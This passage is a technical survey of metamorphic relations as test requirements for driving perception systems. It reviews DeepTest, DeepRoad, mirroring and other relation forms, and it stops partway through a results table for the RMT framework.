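# Metamorphic relations as requirements for perception systems without ground truth

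## Checking perception without knowing the right answer

A perception system is software that turns raw sensor data into a description of the surroundings, or directly into an action. In a self-driving car, the data come mainly from cameras and lidar, a sensor that sends out laser pulses and measures the distance to whatever reflects them. A camera image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A lidar scan is a cloud of points in space, often 100,000 or more.

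The output depends on the system. DAVE-2, a neural network that NVIDIA released in 2016, predicts a steering angle from a single front camera's image (Zhang, Zhang et al., *DeepRoad*, 2018). An object detector returns a list of boxes around things in the image, each with a label such as "car" or "pedestrian". A lidar obstacle detector takes in three-dimensional points and returns a set of obstacles with positions and sizes.

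Testing a perception system requires a way to tell right outputs from wrong ones, but for most inputs testers don't have one. A metamorphic relation is a requirement on how the outputs for two or more related inputs should compare, so testers can check it without knowing the correct output for any of them. For example, the steering angle for a stretch of road should be about the same in the rain as in dry weather.

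### Why nobody can write the answer over pixels

A computer can check a sorting program's output because the correct output is exactly defined as the same items in order. To specify just as exactly that a system must detect every pedestrian in an image, someone would have to define, in terms of pixel values, which images contain pedestrians and where. In *CAMUS*, a proposal for formally verifying perception software, Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019) point out that no such definition exists, least of all one that copes with weather, light and camera angle. They add that a method that could identify the number and location of pedestrians in any image without mistakes would already have solved the perception system's problem.

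Defining a pedestrian in ordinary language does not work much better. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) starts with the dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", and finds that each term leads to another that needs defining. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, try conditions instead. An object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing, is almost certainly a pedestrian, but this rule misses someone in a wheelchair or someone whose head is behind a sign. Practically every pedestrian is under eight feet tall, but that condition also fits other objects, such as letterboxes. A program that looks for legs also needs a definition of a leg in pixels, which raises the same difficulty.

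In practice, engineers specify the concept of a pedestrian by putting pictures of pedestrians in a training set, according to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021). *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) describes the training data as an implicit and imprecise specification, but notes that robustness to changes in the input has a natural mathematical formulation. Metamorphic relations depend on this difference. Anyone can write down that the answer should stay the same when the picture gets slightly darker, even though nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like.

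### The oracle problem

Software testers faced this difficulty long before cars used neural networks. They call any means of deciding whether a system's output for a given input is correct a test oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to William Howden in 1978. The paper formally defines an oracle as a partial function that maps a record of the system's inputs and outputs to true or false, and may have no value for some records.

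The oracle problem is the difficulty of obtaining a test oracle. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2018), a review of the field, includes two situations: no oracle exists, or one exists but takes too many resources to use. Perception mostly falls under the second. A person can mark the pedestrians in a photograph, and the marks then serve as ground truth, the reference answer for that input. (Barr and colleagues reserve "ground truth" for an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer, whereas human labels can be wrong.) But each new image needs its own labels. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) still lists the oracle problem as a major bottleneck in validating automated driving.

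### Two runs in place of one answer

Metamorphic testing began with *Metamorphic Testing*, a technical report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998). Testers usually set aside tests that had revealed no error, but the report argued that these tests still hold useful information and that testers could build new tests from them. The method is called metamorphic because new test cases evolve out of old ones.

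One of the report's examples is a program that solves systems of linear equations. Given three equations, a faulty version returns the correct solution, (0, 0, ⅓). Swapping the second and third equations should not change the result, but the program then reports that there is no solution. Substituting the first answer back into the equations would not have revealed the fault, because that answer was correct.

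The sine function is a simpler case, because sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every angle, or sin(180 − x) in degrees. Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2004), in *Metamorphic Testing and Beyond*, imagine a program that returns 0.8415 for 57.3 degrees. A tester without a table of sines cannot easily tell whether that is right, but can run the program again on 180 − 57.3 = 122.7 degrees. If the result is 0.8402, the program has a fault somewhere.

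The same paper describes an experiment with a faulty sine program that gave correct results for five angles whose sines are commonly taught at school (0, π/6, π/4, π/3 and π/2). The researchers then checked ten identities at each of those angles, allowing for rounding errors, and 25 of the 50 checks failed. Some identities exposed the fault much more often than others. One failed at every angle and sin(x) = sin(π − x) failed at two, but sin(x) = sin(x + 2π) never failed, so a tester who used only that identity would have missed the fault.

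A relation need not be an equality. A search for "lidar" should return every page that a search for "lidar" and "fog" returns. Nobody knows the full list of pages that belong in either result, but a page that appears only in the narrower search exposes a mistake. In the 2018 review's database example, a query asks for all records that meet at least one of several conditions, and if the tester drops a condition, the new result should be a subset of the old one.

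### The general form

Many relations, including most of those that people write for perception, fit one equation. Let f be the system, T a transformation of its inputs and S a transformation of its outputs. The requirement is then

f(T(x)) = S(f(x))

for every input x that the relation covers. In words: transforming the input and then running the system should give the same result as running the system and then transforming the output. The original x is the source input, and T(x) is the follow-up input. Zhang and colleagues and Salay and Czarnecki both use this equation, with different letters.

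In the first sine example, T turns x into π − x and S leaves the output unchanged, so the requirement is called invariance. In another identity, sin(−x) = −sin(x), T and S both flip the sign. This is an equivariance requirement, meaning that S changes the output in a known way to match the change in the input.

The right S depends on the kind of output the system gives as well as on T. Suppose T shifts a picture's content ten pixels to the right, with nothing important leaving the frame. A classifier that outputs only "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian" should give the same output, but a detector that draws boxes should move each box ten pixels to the right.

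The equation covers only some metamorphic relations. The 2018 review defines a metamorphic relation as a necessary property over two or more inputs and their outputs. This includes the search example, where "is contained in" replaces the equals sign, and relations whose follow-up inputs depend on the first output. For example, if a route planner returns a shortest path from a to b that runs through c, the tester can ask for the shortest paths from a to c and from c to b, whose lengths must add up to that of the whole path. The rule that a sine lies between −1 and 1 is a good check, but it is not a metamorphic relation because it concerns a single input.

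### One test from start to finish

Suppose a tester is checking a network that turns a camera image into a steering angle. The source input could be a frame from a drive in dry weather, and it needs no label. The transformation T adds rain to the picture without changing the road, so S does nothing. The network outputs 10 degrees to the left for the dry frame and 2 degrees to the left for the rainy one. If the tester decided beforehand to allow differences of up to 3 degrees, this pair is a violation because the angles differ by 8 degrees.

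Once the tester has chosen T, S and the permitted difference, a script can repeat this procedure on every frame of the drive, as Zhang and colleagues did with synthetic snow and rain. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) emphasizes that a relation has to be defined only once and can then serve as the oracle for any number of automatically generated tests.

One limitation of this method is that a violation doesn't show which of the two runs went wrong. The network may have steered correctly in the dry and incorrectly in the rain, or the reverse, or both angles may have been wrong. The 2018 review treats this imprecision as intrinsic to the method. At least one of the inputs is related to the fault, but identifying which one requires an oracle.

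### Correct, unchanged, and nearly unchanged

People discussing such tests easily confuse three statements. The first is that the output is correct, f(x) = y, where y is the right answer. Checking this requires ground truth. The second is that the output stays the same when T transforms the input, f(T(x)) = f(x), which can be checked with only two runs. The third and weakest is that the output stays within a tolerance, |f(T(x)) − f(x)| ≤ ε, where ε is the largest change that does not count as a violation.

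Suppose the right angle for a bend is 10 degrees to the left in any weather, and the tolerance is 3 degrees. The statements then come apart like this:

| Output for dry frame | Output for rainy frame | Correct? | Unchanged? | Unchanged within 3°? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 10° | both | yes | yes |
| 2° | 2° | neither | yes | yes |
| 10° | 12° | dry frame only | no | yes |
| 2° | 10° | rainy frame only | no | no |

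A network that produces the second row steers too little in all weathers but passes the test perfectly, so passing doesn't prove that a network is correct. In the last row, the network breaks the relation because it steers wrongly on the original picture, even though it steers correctly on the rainy one the tester altered.

The third row shows why testers use a tolerance. Zhang and colleagues call exact equality too strong to be practical, since a small change in angle may still be safe, and they count an inconsistency only when the difference exceeds an error bound. In the sine experiment, the identity holds exactly and the tolerance covers rounding in the computer's arithmetic, whereas the steering tolerance is a judgement about how much difference is harmless, and somebody has to be able to defend the number. For this reason, some testers want more detailed verdicts. *Domain-Validity-Gated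 Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* (2026), which concerns learned models in science, distinguishes a plain failure from a numerical tolerance issue and from an input outside the relation's domain.

### A requirement is more than a bug hunt

When the goal is to find bugs, a metamorphic relation can be a rule of thumb. One interesting violation makes the effort worthwhile, and a false alarm wastes only a little time. Zhang and colleagues take this approach when they say that an inconsistency "may indicate" a problem with correctness or robustness.

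A requirement commits its writer to more, because it makes a claim about every input in some range:

for all x in D and all T in a given family, the distance between f(T(x)) and S(f(x)) is at most ε.

Here D might be daytime images of marked roads, and the family might be rain up to some intensity. Whoever writes the requirement has to fix D, the family, S and ε before looking at the results; otherwise they could excuse any awkward violation as an exception. One genuine violation then shows that the system does not conform, but even a thousand passed tests make conformity more plausible without proving it, because they leave the rest of D untested.

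A requirement also needs a justification, and for perception it comes from a different source than for the sine function. In the 2018 review's original sense, a necessary property is one that testers can deduce logically from the algorithm the program implements. Without a definition of a correct output for pedestrians, testers can deduce little, so a relation rests largely on what people expect of the system. The review describes a case where users expected a property that the algorithm didn't have. Testers checked software for k-nearest neighbours, a method that classifies a new item by looking at the most similar known items. Users expected that the order of the class labels would not affect the result. The software violated that relation, and investigation showed that the algorithm itself lacked the property. The violation was a false alarm for a programmer checking the code against the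 algorithm, but it meant that the product was wrong for users who needed the property, even if the code implemented the algorithm faithfully.

Salay and Czarnecki include metamorphic relations as requirements in a development process for machine learning. The process adapts ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. Since a complete specification of a pedestrian detector is out of reach, they ask developers for the strongest partial specification they can write, together with requirements on the data. They propose invariants and equivariants as parts of that specification. Each such constraint applies to all input-output pairs, potentially infinitely many, while a labelled data set covers a finite number. A complete specification would already imply these relations, but when the specification is partial, adding them can rule out behaviour that the rest of it permits.

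## Steering under simulated weather: DeepTest and DeepRoad

Two early studies applied metamorphic relations to networks that steer. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) built a tool called DeepTest, and Zhang and colleagues (2018) followed with DeepRoad. Steering suits the method because the output is one number, so two runs can be compared by subtraction.

Both teams took their networks from a public competition. Udacity, an online teaching company, was developing an open-source self-driving car and asked entrants to predict, from camera images, the steering angle a human driver chose. *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction* (Oinar and Kim, 2022) describes the score as the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and human angles. The test video has 5,614 frames, which at 20 frames per second is less than five minutes of driving,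 all in sunshine.

Tian and colleagues interpreted the recorded angles as ranging from −25 to +25 degrees, scaled to between −1 and 1. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues used the same interpretation in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021) but could not find the unit stated anywhere else, so converting these networks' errors into degrees is a little uncertain.

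### DeepTest's networks and transformations

Tian and colleagues tested the entries that came second, third and sixth, which were all written with a software library that their tool supported.

- Rambo, in second place, merges the outputs of three convolutional networks, which scan an image with small repeated filters. It takes in the differences between three consecutive frames, not the frames themselves.
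- Chauffeur, in third, uses one convolutional network to reduce each frame to a set of features. A second network, which keeps a memory of earlier inputs, then predicts the angle from the previous 100 frames.
- Epoch, in sixth, is a single convolutional network. Its trained version was not public, so Tian and colleagues trained their own copy from the team's instructions and got a somewhat larger error than the original team had reported (0.10 against 0.08).

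For Rambo and Chauffeur, then, the source input is really a short stretch of video.

The tool can change a picture in nine ways. It can brighten it by adding between 10 and 100 to every pixel value, or raise the contrast by multiplying every value by 1.2 to 3. It can shift the picture by 10 to 100 pixels both across and down, enlarge it by a factor of 1.5 to 6, slant it sideways, rotate it by 3 to 30 degrees, or blur it with one of four standard filters. It can also add fog or rain, effects that Tian and colleagues created by combining several Adobe Photoshop filters.

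DeepTest can also combine changes, using a search guided by neuron coverage. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a set level (here 0.2, after scaling) for at least one test image. The search applies two randomly chosen changes to an image and keeps the result if it activates neurons that no earlier image activated. It queues the changes that worked for the next attempt and moves on to another image after a fixed number of failures. Starting from 100 images, it produced 254 new ones for Chauffeur, 221 for Epoch and 864 for Rambo. Coverage of Epoch's neurons rose from 25% to 51%.

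The search relies on the assumption that a network behaves alike on inputs that activate similar neurons, so activating new neurons should produce new behaviour. Researchers have since questioned this. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) starts from earlier work in which Yan and colleagues doubted whether coverage criteria are useful for testing neural networks. Most of DeepTest's results don't depend on whether the assumption holds, because the search accounts for only about an eighth of the violations.

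### A relation that uses human labels

Tian and colleagues begin with the obvious relation. If the network gives the angle θ₀ for a picture and θₜ for the same picture in fog, then θₜ = θ₀. They reject it as too strict, because it would raise many false alarms. What they used instead is

(label − θₜ)² ≤ λ · MSE

The label is the human driver's steering angle for the original frame. MSE is the network's mean squared error over the original frames, and λ is a number the tester chooses.

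By the usual definition, this is hardly a metamorphic relation, although it resembles the identical-angle relation with a tolerance added. The network's output for the original image enters only as one of thousands averaged into the MSE. The check compares the output for the altered image with a human label, assuming that fog leaves the label valid. DeepTest therefore needs ground truth for every source image and can only use footage with recorded correct steering angles.

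The two checks can also disagree. In the example of a bend where the driver steered 10 degrees to the left, with a tolerance of 3 degrees, a network that outputs 2 degrees in all weathers passes the identical-angle relation but fails DeepTest's check. A network that outputs 7.5 degrees in sunshine and 12.5 in fog passes DeepTest's check, although the fog changed its output by 5 degrees.

Using labels does have one advantage. A DeepTest violation shows that the output for the transformed picture is the wrong one, provided the label still holds. For the pictures that failed, Tian and colleagues found that the networks' mean squared error was 0.035 on the originals and 0.41 on the transformed versions. The error on the transformed versions is bound to be high, because pictures entered the group by having large errors, but the low error on the originals suggests that the networks had mostly steered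 about right before the change.

Because the tolerance is a multiple of the network's own error, a less accurate network is allowed larger deviations. It is hard to say how large, because the published errors seem to be mislabelled. Tian and colleagues list a reported MSE of 0.06 for both Rambo and Chauffeur. Udacity scored root-mean-square error, however, and on that measure Oinar and Kim give 0.056 for Rambo and Ul Haq and colleagues give 0.058 for Chauffeur, both of which round to 0.06. Tian and colleagues measured 0.05 for Rambo themselves. With λ = 5, Rambo may differ from the human driver by up to 12.5 degrees if that figure is the mean squared error, but by only 2.8 degrees if it is its square root. For Epoch, the corresponding limits are 17.7 and 5.6 degrees.

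### What DeepTest counted

Some transformations change the correct steering angle. Tian and colleagues point out that there is no automatic way to determine how a car should steer when the image is rotated by 30 degrees. They therefore keep a simple transformation at a given strength only if the network's mean squared error on the transformed images stays within ε of its error on the originals.

The filter removes many false alarms, but which tests count as fair depends on the network under test. If a network failed on nearly every strongly brightened picture, its average error would rise, the filter would drop that level of brightness, and those failures would not be counted. The remaining failures come from transformations that the network handles well on average but gets badly wrong on some frames.

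DeepTest does not apply the filter to images made with fog, rain or the guided search. Tian and colleagues argue that fog and rain should not change the steering angle, and that an image combining several transformations has no single one to filter out. As a result, 6,009 of the 6,339 violations in their headline count never went through the filter.

They reported counts for every whole value of λ from 1 to 10. With ε = 0.03, a selection looks like this:

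| λ | Simple transformations | Fog | Rain | Guided search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 | 1,148 | 39,690 |
| 2 | 6,778 | 6,503 | 2,650 | 1,026 | 16,957 |
| 3 | 2,414 | 5,452 | 1,483 | 930 | 10,279 |
| 5 | 330 | 4,448 | 741 | 820 | 6,339 |
| 7 | 89 | 3,732 | 287 | 721 | 4,829 |
| 10 | 3 | 2,801 | 63 | 597 | 3,464 |

The total falls by a factor of more than eleven from the top row to the bottom, with the same networks and the same pictures. For simple transformations the filter matters as well: at λ = 5 the count ranges from 95 with ε = 0.01 to 641 with ε = 0.05. So "DeepTest found thousands of errors" is true at every λ in the table, but the particular number 6,339 is a consequence of choosing λ = 5 and ε = 0.03. (In the paper's running text the fog and rain figures have changed places. Its tables agree with each other, and the figures here follow them.)

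The rates of decline are more informative than any single row. Violations from simple transformations almost disappear by λ = 10, so nearly all of them were moderate errors. About 31% of the fog violations survive, which means that many of those errors were very large. The breakdown by network, at λ = 5, shows where they came from:

| | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple transformations | 152 | 129 | 49 |
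| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 |
| Guided search | 89 | 65 | 666 |
| Total | 1,092 | 393 | 4,854 |

Rambo's violations in fog make up 65% of all the violations DeepTest found. Yet of the three networks, Rambo had the smallest error on the original frames and the fewest violations for rain and for simple transformations. Testing only with rain would have made it look like the most robust. Tian and colleagues don't explain the fog result. Rambo works from differences between successive frames, which fog would shrink by lowering the contrast, but nobody has tested whether this is the cause.

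Tian and colleagues then checked the reported pictures by eye and agreed that 130, about 2% of the total, were false positives, where the network's angle was safe. The share was higher for simple transformations (27 of 330, or 8%) than for fog (34 of 4,448, or less than 1%). They describe this check, which relied on still pictures, as subjective and approximate. They also retrained Epoch on some of the foggy and rainy pictures, which reduced its error on the rest.

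### DeepRoad's learned snow and rain

Zhang and colleagues thought DeepTest's weather looked artificial. They also wanted to simulate snow, which changes the look of the road and trees in ways a simple filter cannot reproduce. They used UNIT, a published method for training a neural network to translate pictures from one style to another.

UNIT has an encoder and a generator for each kind of weather. An encoder compresses a picture into a list of numbers, and a generator turns such a list back into a picture. Training pushes the two encoders towards producing the same numbers for the same scene, whatever the weather. To make a snowy frame, Zhang and colleagues pass a sunny frame through the sunny encoder and the result through the snowy generator.

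Training has three objectives. Encoding a picture and regenerating it in its own style should reproduce it. A separate network trained to distinguish generated pictures from real footage should be unable to do so. Finally, a frame translated into snow and back should match the original. The method doesn't need pairs of pictures showing the same road in two kinds of weather, which would be very hard to collect.

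The weather footage came from YouTube. Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 frames from a 29-minute drive through heavy snow and 1,000 from a 69-minute recording of hard rain, listed in the preprint as "Rain on a car roof". They manually removed frames that showed windscreen wipers. They used the trained translators to convert two sunny stretches of Udacity video, which were 15,212 and 5,614 frames long.

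Their relation is the one that DeepTest set aside, with a fixed tolerance:

|f(x) − f(T(x))| ≤ ε

Here x is the sunny frame and T(x) its snowy or rainy version. This compares two outputs and uses no labels, so it could run on any dashcam video. The networks were Chauffeur again, Autumn, and Rwightman, whose internal design is not public. These are the numbers of frames on which the angle changed by more than each bound:

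| Weather | Network | 10° | 20° | 30° | 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | Autumn | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
| Snow | Chauffeur | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Snow | Rwightman | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Rain | Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Rain | Chauffeur | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rain | Rwightman | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

All 24 counts are the same in the preprint and the version published at a software engineering conference later in 2018. The conference version adds a module that rejects unfamiliar inputs and a discussion of weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues do not give the total number of frames for each count. If the total covers both stretches of video, 20,826 frames, then snow changed Autumn's steering angle by more than 10 degrees on 56% of them and Rwightman's on under 2%.

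Autumn and Chauffeur had both ranked above Rwightman in the competition, so ranking the networks by accuracy in sunshine gives a different order from ranking them by stability in bad weather. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method can measure robustness as well as find faults. It measures robustness only in the narrow sense of steady output, since a network that steered straight ahead in all weather would rank first. Even the comparison between types of weather depends on the bound. Rwightman violates the relation more often in rain than in snow at a bound of 10 degrees, but more often in snow at 20.

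### Why one count never changes

Autumn's rain count is 5,279 at all four bounds, which is odd because the counts in every other row fall as the bound rises from 10 to 40 degrees. Taken at face value, Autumn's row means that in every frame, rain changed the steering angle either by 10 degrees or less or by more than 40.

Zhang and colleagues don't discuss the repetition. They suggest that Autumn has the most violations overall because it is purely a convolutional network and makes no use of earlier frames. That explanation doesn't fit well with Autumn's design. Oinar and Kim describe its input as a weighted average of several recent images of optical flow, the apparent motion of each part of the scene from one frame to the next. Autumn therefore receives information from earlier frames, although it has no memory of its own.

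Optical flow itself could be causing the errors. UNIT translates each frame separately, so the rain in one frame may not line up with the rain in the next, and a program that calculates motion might then detect movement everywhere. Oinar and Kim make a related criticism of Autumn, that when an uneven road shakes the camera, a network given only motion as input may treat the shaking as a change of direction. This could explain large errors, but not the absence of medium-sized ones, especially since Autumn's snow counts do decline.

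A change of more than 40 degrees is also suspicious. If angles run from −25 to +25, such a change takes the wheels from nearly full lock on one side to nearly full lock on the other. Ul Haq and colleagues note that a steering angle above 3 degrees in the 5,614-frame video indicates a real bend, and they measured Autumn's average error on that video at under 1 degree, so most of its sunny predictions there must be small. For rain to change those predictions by more than 40 degrees, Autumn would have to output angles that the wheels cannot reach.

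A few explanations remain. The network may have jumped to an extreme constant value on rainy input. There may have been a mistake in converting its output to degrees, a step Zhang and colleagues do not describe. Part of the rainy video may have been misprocessed (5,279 is 94% of the shorter stretch), or somebody may have copied one number across the row. The published figures are not enough to tell which is correct. Until someone reruns the experiment, the row is poor evidence about how Autumn drives in the rain, and it would be unwise to quote 5,279 as a number of driving errors.

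### From violations to driving

The two studies did show that networks near the top of a public leaderboard can change their steering drastically when software alters the weather in a picture, and that a script can find thousands of such cases. Testing on the sunny video had not revealed this. Even without the doubtful row, Chauffeur's 4,839 violations in snow are far too many to dismiss as a few odd frames.

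The number of violations can far exceed the number of faults. Neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical, so a single weakness can produce hundreds of violations in a row, and Rambo's 4,112 in fog may well have one cause. The count also doesn't give a failure rate for real weather, since Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their generator may drop trees or cars from a scene. They also expect a more complex network trained on more data to show far fewer inconsistencies.

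A network may also be reacting to the artificial look of a picture rather than to the weather in it. Ul Haq and colleagues matched 92 simulated sunny drives with stretches of the real video that had similar steering. In 31 pairs, Chauffeur's average error was more than 2.5 degrees higher on the simulated pictures than on the real ones, and the reverse never occurred. The researchers suggest that Chauffeur had overfitted to the texture of real photographs. This could also explain some of its violations in artificial snow.

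The largest gap is that no car moved in either study. DeepTest and DeepRoad fed recorded frames to a network and logged the steering angles, so the network's output never affected the next frame. On the road, a wrong angle shifts the car and changes the next view the network has to respond to, so errors may cancel out or build up.

To measure how much this matters, Ul Haq and colleagues connected Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda (the winner of the Udacity competition) to a driving simulator and ran 90 scenarios with varied roads, traffic and weather. For each scenario, they first checked each network frame by frame, accepting an average steering error below 2.5 degrees. Then they let it steer, and accepted the drive if the car stayed within about one metre of the centre of its lane. They chose the 2.5-degree limit because a constant error of that size would carry a car one metre off course in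 2.7 seconds at 30 kilometres per hour. By the same calculation, DeepRoad's smallest bound of 10 degrees corresponds to about four metres.

The two verdicts disagreed in 41 of the 90 scenarios for Autumn, 57 for Chauffeur and 54 for Komanda. In all but two of these cases, the network passed frame by frame but failed when it steered the car. In one drive, the error was below 1 degree on every frame, but the car still ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane because small errors in the same direction had accumulated.

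Passing a frame-by-frame test is therefore weak evidence of safe steering, but failing one is stronger evidence of unsafe steering. When the average error in a scenario was large, the car nearly always left the safe zone, and in the two exceptions it stayed just inside only because the road was short. This gives some indirect support to DeepTest and DeepRoad, whose violations are mostly large errors. Ul Haq and colleagues averaged the error over a whole drive and measured it against known correct angles, whereas a violation in DeepTest or DeepRoad concerns one frame, and a single bad frame among many good ones might do no harm.

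### The systems that came after

Researchers kept working on the Udacity task for some years. Oinar and Kim's 2022 network uses a transformer, the design behind large language models, to process a sequence of ordinary frames together with optical flow. Its error would have placed it third or fourth in the original competition.

Entries to later driving competitions differ considerably from a network that turns camera frames into one angle. Some divide the job among separate components. In *Analysis of a Modular Autonomous Driving Architecture*, Zhang, Elmahgiubi and colleagues describe a Huawei system that won a track of a 2023 contest held in the CARLA simulator. It has components for sensing, locating the car, perception, tracking others and predicting what they will do, and planning and control. Its perception models draw on language. Other entries keep a single chain from camera to decision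 but make it much larger. OpenDriveLab lists an innovation award for a team that aligned a bird's-eye-view representation of the scene with a large language model to help the model with spatial relationships.

The idea that rain should not change the driving also applies to systems such as planners and object detectors, but their outputs can't be compared by simple subtraction, as steering angles can. A planner returns a path and a detector returns a list of objects, so a tester first has to decide what it means for two paths or two lists to agree.

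## Which properties of perception can be stated as relations

DeepTest and DeepRoad both checked that a steering angle stayed nearly the same when the weather changed. Testers can also require relations other than sameness. The list below gives the main forms of relation for perception, where f is the system, T is the change to the input and S is the matching change to the output.

| Form | Requirement | Example |
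|---|---|---|
| Invariance | f(T(x)) = f(x) | Darkening the picture leaves the steering angle as it was |
| Equivariance | f(T(x)) = S(f(x)) | Mirroring the road reverses the sign of the steering angle |
| Inclusion | f(x) ⊆ f(T(x)) | Adding a parked car that hides nothing removes no other detection |
| Ordered change | f(T(x)) ≤ f(x) | Adding rain does not raise the speed |
| Agreement | f(x₂) = M(f(x₁)) | After the car drives 2 metres forward, a lamp post straight ahead is 2 metres nearer |

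In practice each form also needs a tolerance.

Early work mostly uses invariance relations. *MarMot* (2023), which monitors driving networks as they run, uses four, including ones for lower brightness, higher contrast and slight blur. Its only other relation uses a mirrored image.

Inclusion relations suit systems that return lists. To check one, the tester needs a rule for deciding when two detections are the same object, and that rule differs between boxes in an image and obstacles in a lidar scan. Ordered-change relations are useful when the tester knows which direction the output should change but not by how much.

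For agreement, the second input can be a frame the car records a moment later instead of an edited copy of the first. M corrects for the car's own movement between the two frames. This works well for lamp posts but less well for pedestrians, because nobody knows exactly how they moved. Testers can also generate the second view. *NeRF-To-Real Tester* (2024) uses neural radiance fields, networks that learn a scene from photographs and camera positions and can then render it from new positions. The method looks for inconsistencies in obstacle detection on drones and in the software that underwater vehicles use to locate themselves.

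Agreement across sensors means, for example, that a camera detector and a lidar detector report the same obstacles in the area both can see. If the detectors are separate programs, the comparison is closer to differential testing, which checks that two programs doing the same job give the same result.

### Knowing the effect on the right answer

All these forms share a condition. The tester has to know in advance how the transformation affects the correct answer, though not what the correct answer is. Let c(x) be the correct output for x. An equivariance requirement is fair only if

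c(T(x)) = S(c(x))

for every x it covers, and an ordered change is fair only if c(T(x)) ≤ c(x). Anyone can see that a mirrored bend needs the opposite steering without knowing how sharp the bend is.

If the condition fails, a perfect system violates the relation, so any system that satisfies it must be wrong on at least one of the two inputs.

A metamorphic relation has to fit the particular output as well as the transformation. Suppose a network predicts both steering angle and speed, and the transformation adds rain. Rain doesn't move the road, so the steering angle should stay the same, but it lengthens braking distances, so the speed should fall or at least not rise. A tester who required both outputs to stay the same would penalise the network for slowing down.

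### The mirrored road

Mirroring a picture w pixels wide moves the pixel in column i to column w − 1 − i, and the steering angle changes from θ to −θ to match. *Robust Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Vehicles using End-to-End Imitation Learning* (2020) gives both formulas and uses them to balance left and right turns in training data. It mirrors only the pictures from the centre camera. Mirroring a side camera's picture swaps the left and right viewpoints, which would make that camera's steering correction wrong.

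Mirroring can fail even though the geometry is sound, because roads are not symmetrical. *Deep Steering* (2017) shows three mirrored frames with this problem. In one, a right turn becomes a left turn that breaks the rule of driving on the right. In another, the yellow lane marking, an important cue for steering, changes sides. In the third, the text on a speed-limit sign is reversed.

The road in a mirrored picture still bends in a known direction, so −θ may well be the right steering angle for following the lane. However, the picture now shows a place where people drive on the left, and a system built for American roads may not have to handle that. If it fails, it may be because it relies on the yellow line being on its left, which is reasonable in America.

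*Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* (2025) illustrates how much these details matter. A model trained on ordinary US images deviated by between −50 and +40 degrees when driving on the left. A model trained on mirrored US images did worse. Its predictions swung between −60 and +80 degrees with many sudden reversals, which the paper attributes to mirrored signs and reversed lane structures. The lowest error came from a model trained on mirrored images and then fine-tuned further, so mirrored US images alone were a poor substitute for real left-hand driving.

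The manoeuvre matters too. As *MarMot* points out, the mirror relation is not valid for overtaking, which is usually possible from one side only.

One way to avoid this problem is to mirror something less detailed than a photograph. *Evaluating Human Trajectory Prediction with Metamorphic Testing* (2024) tests software that predicts where people will walk, and it mirrors a segmentation map, which marks each region of the scene by type. Mirroring the photograph would make the word "Slow" on the street unreadable, but the map contains no writing. However, such a test does not cover the part of the system that produced the map.

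### The drone and the sun

Sometimes a transformation changes something the tester did not mean to change. *Metamorphic Model-Based Testing of Autonomous Systems* (Lindvall, Porter and colleagues, 2017) tested a drone's control software in simulation. The relations required the drone to behave consistently when the scene was rotated or shifted, with various arrangements of obstacles. One violation led to the discovery of a fault in the obstacle-avoidance algorithm, which was sensitive to certain numerical values and could make the drone crash.

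Another fault appeared only after hundreds of tests with rotated scenes. The drone had trouble landing in some orientations. The researchers had rotated every object in the scene except the sun, so a shadow sometimes fell on the landing pad and disrupted the drone's vision system.

The relation did not strictly apply to these tests, because the light had changed as well as the orientation. The fault was still real, since a drone should be able to land in a shadow, and a vision sensor less sensitive to lighting fixed it. But the drone had violated a different requirement, invariance to shadows, which nobody had written down. If the shadow had been dark enough to hide the pad from any camera, the same oversight would have produced a false alarm.

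### Rules in plain language

Somebody has to think of the relations in the first place. In DeepTest and DeepRoad, the researchers chose a few and built them into the program. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *A Declarative Metamorphic Testing Framework for Autonomous Driving*, wanted testers to be able to write their own, starting from driving handbooks. Their tool, RMT, accepts if-then rules in English, for example that the car should slow down by at least 30% if a pedestrian appears on the roadside. It processes a rule in four steps:

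1. A parser looks for the object in the "if" part and matches it to a prepared list of things found in traffic scenes. "Person" counts as "pedestrian" because a dictionary-based similarity score puts the two words close enough together.
2. It matches the verb to one of three operations: add, remove or replace. "Appears" means add.
3. It turns the "then" part into a formula, with x₁ for the output on the original picture and x₂ for the output on the new one. "Slow down" becomes x₁ > x₂, "slow down at least 30%" becomes (x₁ − x₂)/x₁ ≥ 30%, and "keep the same" becomes |x₁ − x₂| ≤ δ.
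4. An image generator makes the new picture. It pastes in a pedestrian cut out of another photograph, redraws the scene without lane lines, or turns day into night with UNIT, the method that DeepRoad used for snow.

Deng and colleagues trained three networks on A2D2, a set of 41,227 driving images, and held back 942 of them as source inputs. One network was Epoch, which DeepTest had also used. The other two, VGG16 and ResNet101, are image-recognition designs that the researchers adapted to predict a speed or a steering angle. Seven rules gave 3,846 pairs of source and follow-up inputs, and these shares of the pairs were violations:

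| Rule | Epoch | VGG16 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian appears: slow down | 55% | 9% | 13% |
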